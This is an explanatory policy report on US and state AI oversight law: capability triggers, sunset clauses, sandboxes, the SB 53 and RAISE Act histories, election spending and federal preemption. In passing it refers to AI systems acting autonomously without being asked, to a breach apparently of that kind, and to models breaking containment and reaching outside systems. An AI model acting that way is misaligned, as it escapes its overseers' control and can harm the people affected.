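Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell when a trigger has been reached. The company plans to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. METR's best guess for October put the speed-up at roughly that level, but its plausible range extended well above and below it. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, Rodriguez reports. If this trigger had been in a statute, Anthropic and a regulator could have disagreed in good faith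 about whether the duty had begun. A compute threshold would not have helped, because METR found that extra computing power did not cause the speed-up.

A numerical trigger can be just as uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a legal duty applied to models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, nobody could tell from this estimate whether it covered that model.

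The law should therefore say what happens when it is unclear whether a model has the dangerous ability. The duty could apply whenever an independent tester cannot rule out that ability with reasonable confidence, which would give developers a reason to pay for better tests. Some harmless models would then face strict rules, so this approach makes most sense for severe dangers such as engineered epidemics.

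Regulators also need regular updates on whether a trigger is close. The California experts recommend making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They also recommend letting the state limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Sunset clauses

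A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Utah put one in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The Act was due to expire in May 2025, but that year legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. The deadline gave them a reason to review the law after a year.

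Other sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 1976, Colorado began requiring state agencies to justify their existence at regular intervals, and most other states soon copied it. Several later dropped the reviews because they took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The powers may have proved useful, or many members may have feared that voters would blame them for another attack if they let the powers expire.

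A useful law can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 while Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress did not revive it until November, and then for only a few months.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defends sunset clauses for new technology in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), but she wants legislators to evaluate a law before deciding whether to renew it. If a testing requirement expires automatically, AI companies can end it by blocking its renewal, which is usually easier than getting it repealed. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to emergency powers and to exemptions for companies.

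### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. It is unrelated to the sealed computing environments in which developers test models. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one, for financial companies, in 2016. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one for AI. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone they harm.

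Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies entering the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than similar companies outside it. This shows that sandboxes can help start-ups, but not that they protect customers or improve the law. Ranchordás warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) that governments often design such trials badly, which makes it hard to draw general lessons from them. For example, a regulator that admits only the most promising companies will learn little about how others would behave under the same rules.

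Gujarat's pollution trial was a stronger test because it randomly assigned factories to the old or new audit system. A similar trial of frontier AI auditors would be difficult because there are only half a dozen developers. Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, work best when the regulator can limit the harm. A bank could try an AI lending model on 500 customers and compensate any who were treated unfairly, but a supervised trial cannot contain a model once someone has stolen its weights.

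### Legal certainty and the limits on delegation

Before companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, they need to know which rules will apply. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay helps, and any change in the Act's thresholds would affect only duties that arise after the change takes effect. A shorter delay for urgent safety rules would be reasonable if companies could finish training runs already under way, but those models should still have to meet the new rules before release.

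Delegation also moves decisions from elected legislators to officials. American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, but this test is not demanding. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both in 1935, and rejected another challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would probably meet this test because it specifies what the thresholds should achieve and which factors the Under Secretary should consider.

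The Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to find new powers in vague or old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A consumer-protection agency that tried to license frontier models under its existing powers would probably lose in court. Congress therefore needs to state clearly which details of an AI law officials may change.

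Congress cannot copy the EU's system of objections either. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an official's decision by itself. To overturn a rule, both houses must pass a resolution, which the president can veto.

Congress could keep more control by limiting in advance how far the compute threshold can move. For example, it could let the Under Secretary set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations after publishing the reasons and waiting 60 days. Going outside that range would require a new statute. If Epoch's best guess is right, the lower limit would allow for about two years of efficiency gains before Congress had to vote again.

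## How oversight laws are blocked, weakened or overridden

Most AI oversight bills never become law. They can fail during drafting, in committee, in a vote or by veto. If a bill does become law, legislators can still postpone it, and a higher level of government can override it.

### Company drafts

Legislators with few technical staff often look to companies for ideas and even wording. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's leaked draft bill of October 2026 began when policymakers wanted to see its June framework written as a bill. Anthropic then sent a text to a small number of congressional offices. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

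Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Those subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected critics' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected most to a clause that seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Only the federal government could then halt a model, and it would have to meet a very high standard. Calvin thought the bill would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does.

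Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, compared the draft with Anthropic's June framework. The framework said Congress should not displace state law unless the federal rules at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Bores found the draft weaker than the framework and, on internal use and reporting deadlines, weaker than some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed the draft more favourably overall but pointed out that it did not require auditors to hold a government licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least burdensome audits.

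Cimino's reply appears in Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that federal law already displaces state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also wrote that the draft left states free to legislate on child protection and whistleblowers, and that its threshold for catastrophe came from California law. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also argued that some members of Congress will not vote for new federal rules unless the bill restrains regulation elsewhere.

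That last argument fits the Congress that ends in January, but it fits the next one less well. The draft did improve on the state laws in one way, since it would require developers to report any model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. State legislators could add that duty to their own laws without giving up anything in return.

### Committees and their territory

Congressional leaders send each new bill to the committees that cover its subject. A committee's chair can decline to schedule a vote, so when a bill needs several committees, each chair has a chance to stop it. AI touches commerce, defence, intelligence, labour and the courts, each of which has its own committee.

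In a letter of 19 November 2026, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, urged both candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee on AI with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Senator Ruben Gallego had already asked for one. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, promised a joint committee of both houses, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). But Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues report that he has not stated his position.

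The committee chairs were less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a similar panel in their chamber.

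The chairs who oppose a select committee have a reasonable case, because their staff already know the bills and a new committee would spend months hiring. But the existing arrangement has had time to produce results. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI three years ago, and Hickenlooper now says people have the impression that "we haven't done anything". A select committee would help most if it could send its own bills to the Senate floor. Without that power, it would hold hearings while the chairs who opposed it still decided which bills advanced.

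### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit.

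In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thought this limit could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied regardless of whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, fixed neither problem. It kept SB 1047's compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, so a small company with a dangerous model escapes even more easily. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audit, leaving a law mostly about disclosure. This suggests that SB 1047's strictness mattered more to its defeat than the veto message implied, although Newsom's expert group had also recommended starting with transparency.

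SB 53, the weaker bill, attracted support that SB 1047 never had. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only a cautious welcome but endorsed SB 53, arguing that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. It is also easier to strengthen a law that has passed than to revive a vetoed bill, and Newsom's experts have since proposed strengthening SB 53.

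### How New York weakened the RAISE Act after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and the amendments followed in March 2026. New York governors can use such agreements to secure changes to a bill without vetoing it.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
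|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developer may not release them | No ban; developer must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incidents to report | Includes thefts of weights and unrequested autonomous behaviour that show an increased risk of critical harm | California's narrower list |
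| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most harmful change may be the one to the definition of an incident. The original wording would have required a developer to report a stolen model within 72 hours, even if nobody had yet been hurt. It would probably also have covered the Medicare breach as unrequested autonomous behaviour, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended wording probably would not cover the breach.

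Some of the amendments were concessions, but others strengthened the law by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and creating an office with power to write further reporting rules. The amendments also brought New York's law closer to California's, which saves companies some work and weakens their complaint that every state has different rules.

### Money in the 2026 elections

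Bores ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The network favours a single national approach to AI regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, had received half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

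NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost in June. His defeat may discourage other state legislators from sponsoring similar laws, but it is weak evidence that industry money can buy an election, since his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Leading the Future's high success rate is not much better evidence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. The group also lost expensive races, including a South Carolina Senate race on which it spent more than $4.1 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53,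 and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

Super PAC money may matter more for access than for votes. Leading the Future supported Representative Obernolte in his primary, calling him a proven legislative champion on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the group also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, even though he had no primary opponent. Donors usually have some reason to help a candidate who is certain to win. But neither endorsement shows that a member changed a bill in return, and Obernolte's bill is stricter than much of the industry would like.

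Voters may not have known that AI policy was at stake. Leading the Future planned advertisements about issues such as immigration and the economy, and some of the ads would not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By October some of the industry was reconsidering, and Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms.

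### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, lets opponents of regulation undo several state laws with one federal vote. It can also replace weak, inconsistent state laws with a strong federal one, so its effect depends on what Congress substitutes for the state laws.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in a House budget bill | Ban on state AI regulation for ten years | Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
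| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Justice Department to challenge state laws in court | State laws stayed in force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | No state regulation of AI development | Needs an Act of Congress |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Three-year override | Sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | In committee |
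| November 2026 | Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act | Only less strict state laws displaced | Not yet introduced |

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year ban that offered states nothing in exchange. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world in two years, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*, and his company lobbied members of Congress to vote against it. Later versions included federal duties. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from adding to them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

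In June 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

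The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, states could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. They could not impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois Acts as the clause's targets, so the restriction on "new" obligations apparently covers existing laws too.

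### The case for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks do not stop at state lines. In its March framework, the White House similarly called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Unlike an emergency office in Sacramento, a federal agency can draw on classified intelligence about foreign hackers and negotiate with other governments. Under a national framework, companies would also have one set of forms to fill in and one office to call during an incident.

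These are good reasons to have a federal law, but most of them are weaker reasons to abolish the state ones. The three frontier laws are so alike that a developer could satisfy all of them by following the strictest version of each rule. The remaining differences cost little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The case for abolishing the state laws would be stronger if states began imposing conflicting duties, for example if one required a developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

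The November redraft would make federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could set stricter rules. If Congress set a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would replace California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours under either approach. But only a floor would let a state later choose 24 hours, and so respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

A federal floor also creates some disputes. If a federal law required more frequent audits than Illinois but allowed auditors to see less, a court might have to decide which law was stricter. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by telling courts to compare individual duties, not whole laws. The redraft would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau and colleagues. The loss of Obernolte's support could reduce Republican votes for the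 redraft.

### Postponing a law already passed

A legislature can spare companies from a law without repealing it by postponing the date it applies. The EU has done this with its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

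The Commission had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the committees writing them were late. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. Companies can hardly be blamed for not following standards that have not been written. But businesses supply many of the people who write the standards, so if a law takes effect only when the standards are finished, an industry that dislikes the law has a reason to work slowly.

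The delay did not change frontier developers' duties, and the AI Office's power to fine them took effect on schedule. But people whom an automated system might wrongly refuse a job or a loan must wait longer for protection. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions had also still not taken effect in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

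### Competition between countries

Opponents of oversight often argue that it would help China because Chinese developers would catch up while American companies were busy with tests and paperwork. They add that whoever leads in AI may gain a military and economic advantage that is hard to reverse. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Trump officials regard private AI development as critical to national security and say China's industry has been gaining. Chinese models are now close enough to the best American ones that a long delay could matter.

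How much oversight shrinks a country's lead in AI depends on the kind of oversight. If American developers had a six-month lead and a new law delayed every public release by 30 days, their lead in products on sale would shrink to five months and stay there, because each model would be late by the same amount. Their lead in research might not shrink at all, since they could keep using the new model in their own research during the delay. A pause in development would reduce the lead far more, because rivals could gain a day for every day it lasted. Publishing a safety framework takes almost no time.

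China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their systems before offering chatbots to the Chinese public. The comparison is imperfect because these checks concern political content more than catastrophic risk, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from narrowing the gap with American ones. Europe has strict rules and few frontier developers, but it is a poor example for either side because American companies were already far ahead before the AI Act existed.

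Some oversight would protect an American lead in AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House roundtable that the country risked losing its edge if Congress did not act on key security concerns, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of its training without paying for them, so a duty to guard the weights slows competitors more than the developer.

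The government's own actions suggest that competing with China is not always its first concern. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip involved. But that much computing power would probably help Chinese developers more than requiring their American rivals to undergo a yearly audit.

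Countries could reduce the pressure by accepting similar rules together. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, but the agreement does not reassure a government worried about losing a race to China, because China has not joined.

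### Trump and the new Congress

President Trump has called fears that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail it needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports. He seems to object to laws more than to control, since his administration had switched off two of Anthropic's models in June. He also signed an accord in September with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

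In January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but under current Senate rules most bills need 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

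That makes a ban on superintelligence or a powerful new licensing agency unlikely before the next presidential election, unless a serious accident changes Republicans' minds. Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, and Republicans have already sponsored bills on incident reporting, audits and shutdown powers. Congress can also attach a measure to a bill the president wants to sign, as members are trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

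Preemption will probably be the hardest part of any deal. Trump wants one federal standard that leaves states little room to set their own rules, while Democrats have less reason to give up state laws now that they will control both chambers. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force, and states may pass more because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

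The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* predicts hearings and inquiries even if legislation stalls. Committees will be able to subpoena documents about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but they cannot order a company to change a model. The documents could give legislators the evidence for a later law.
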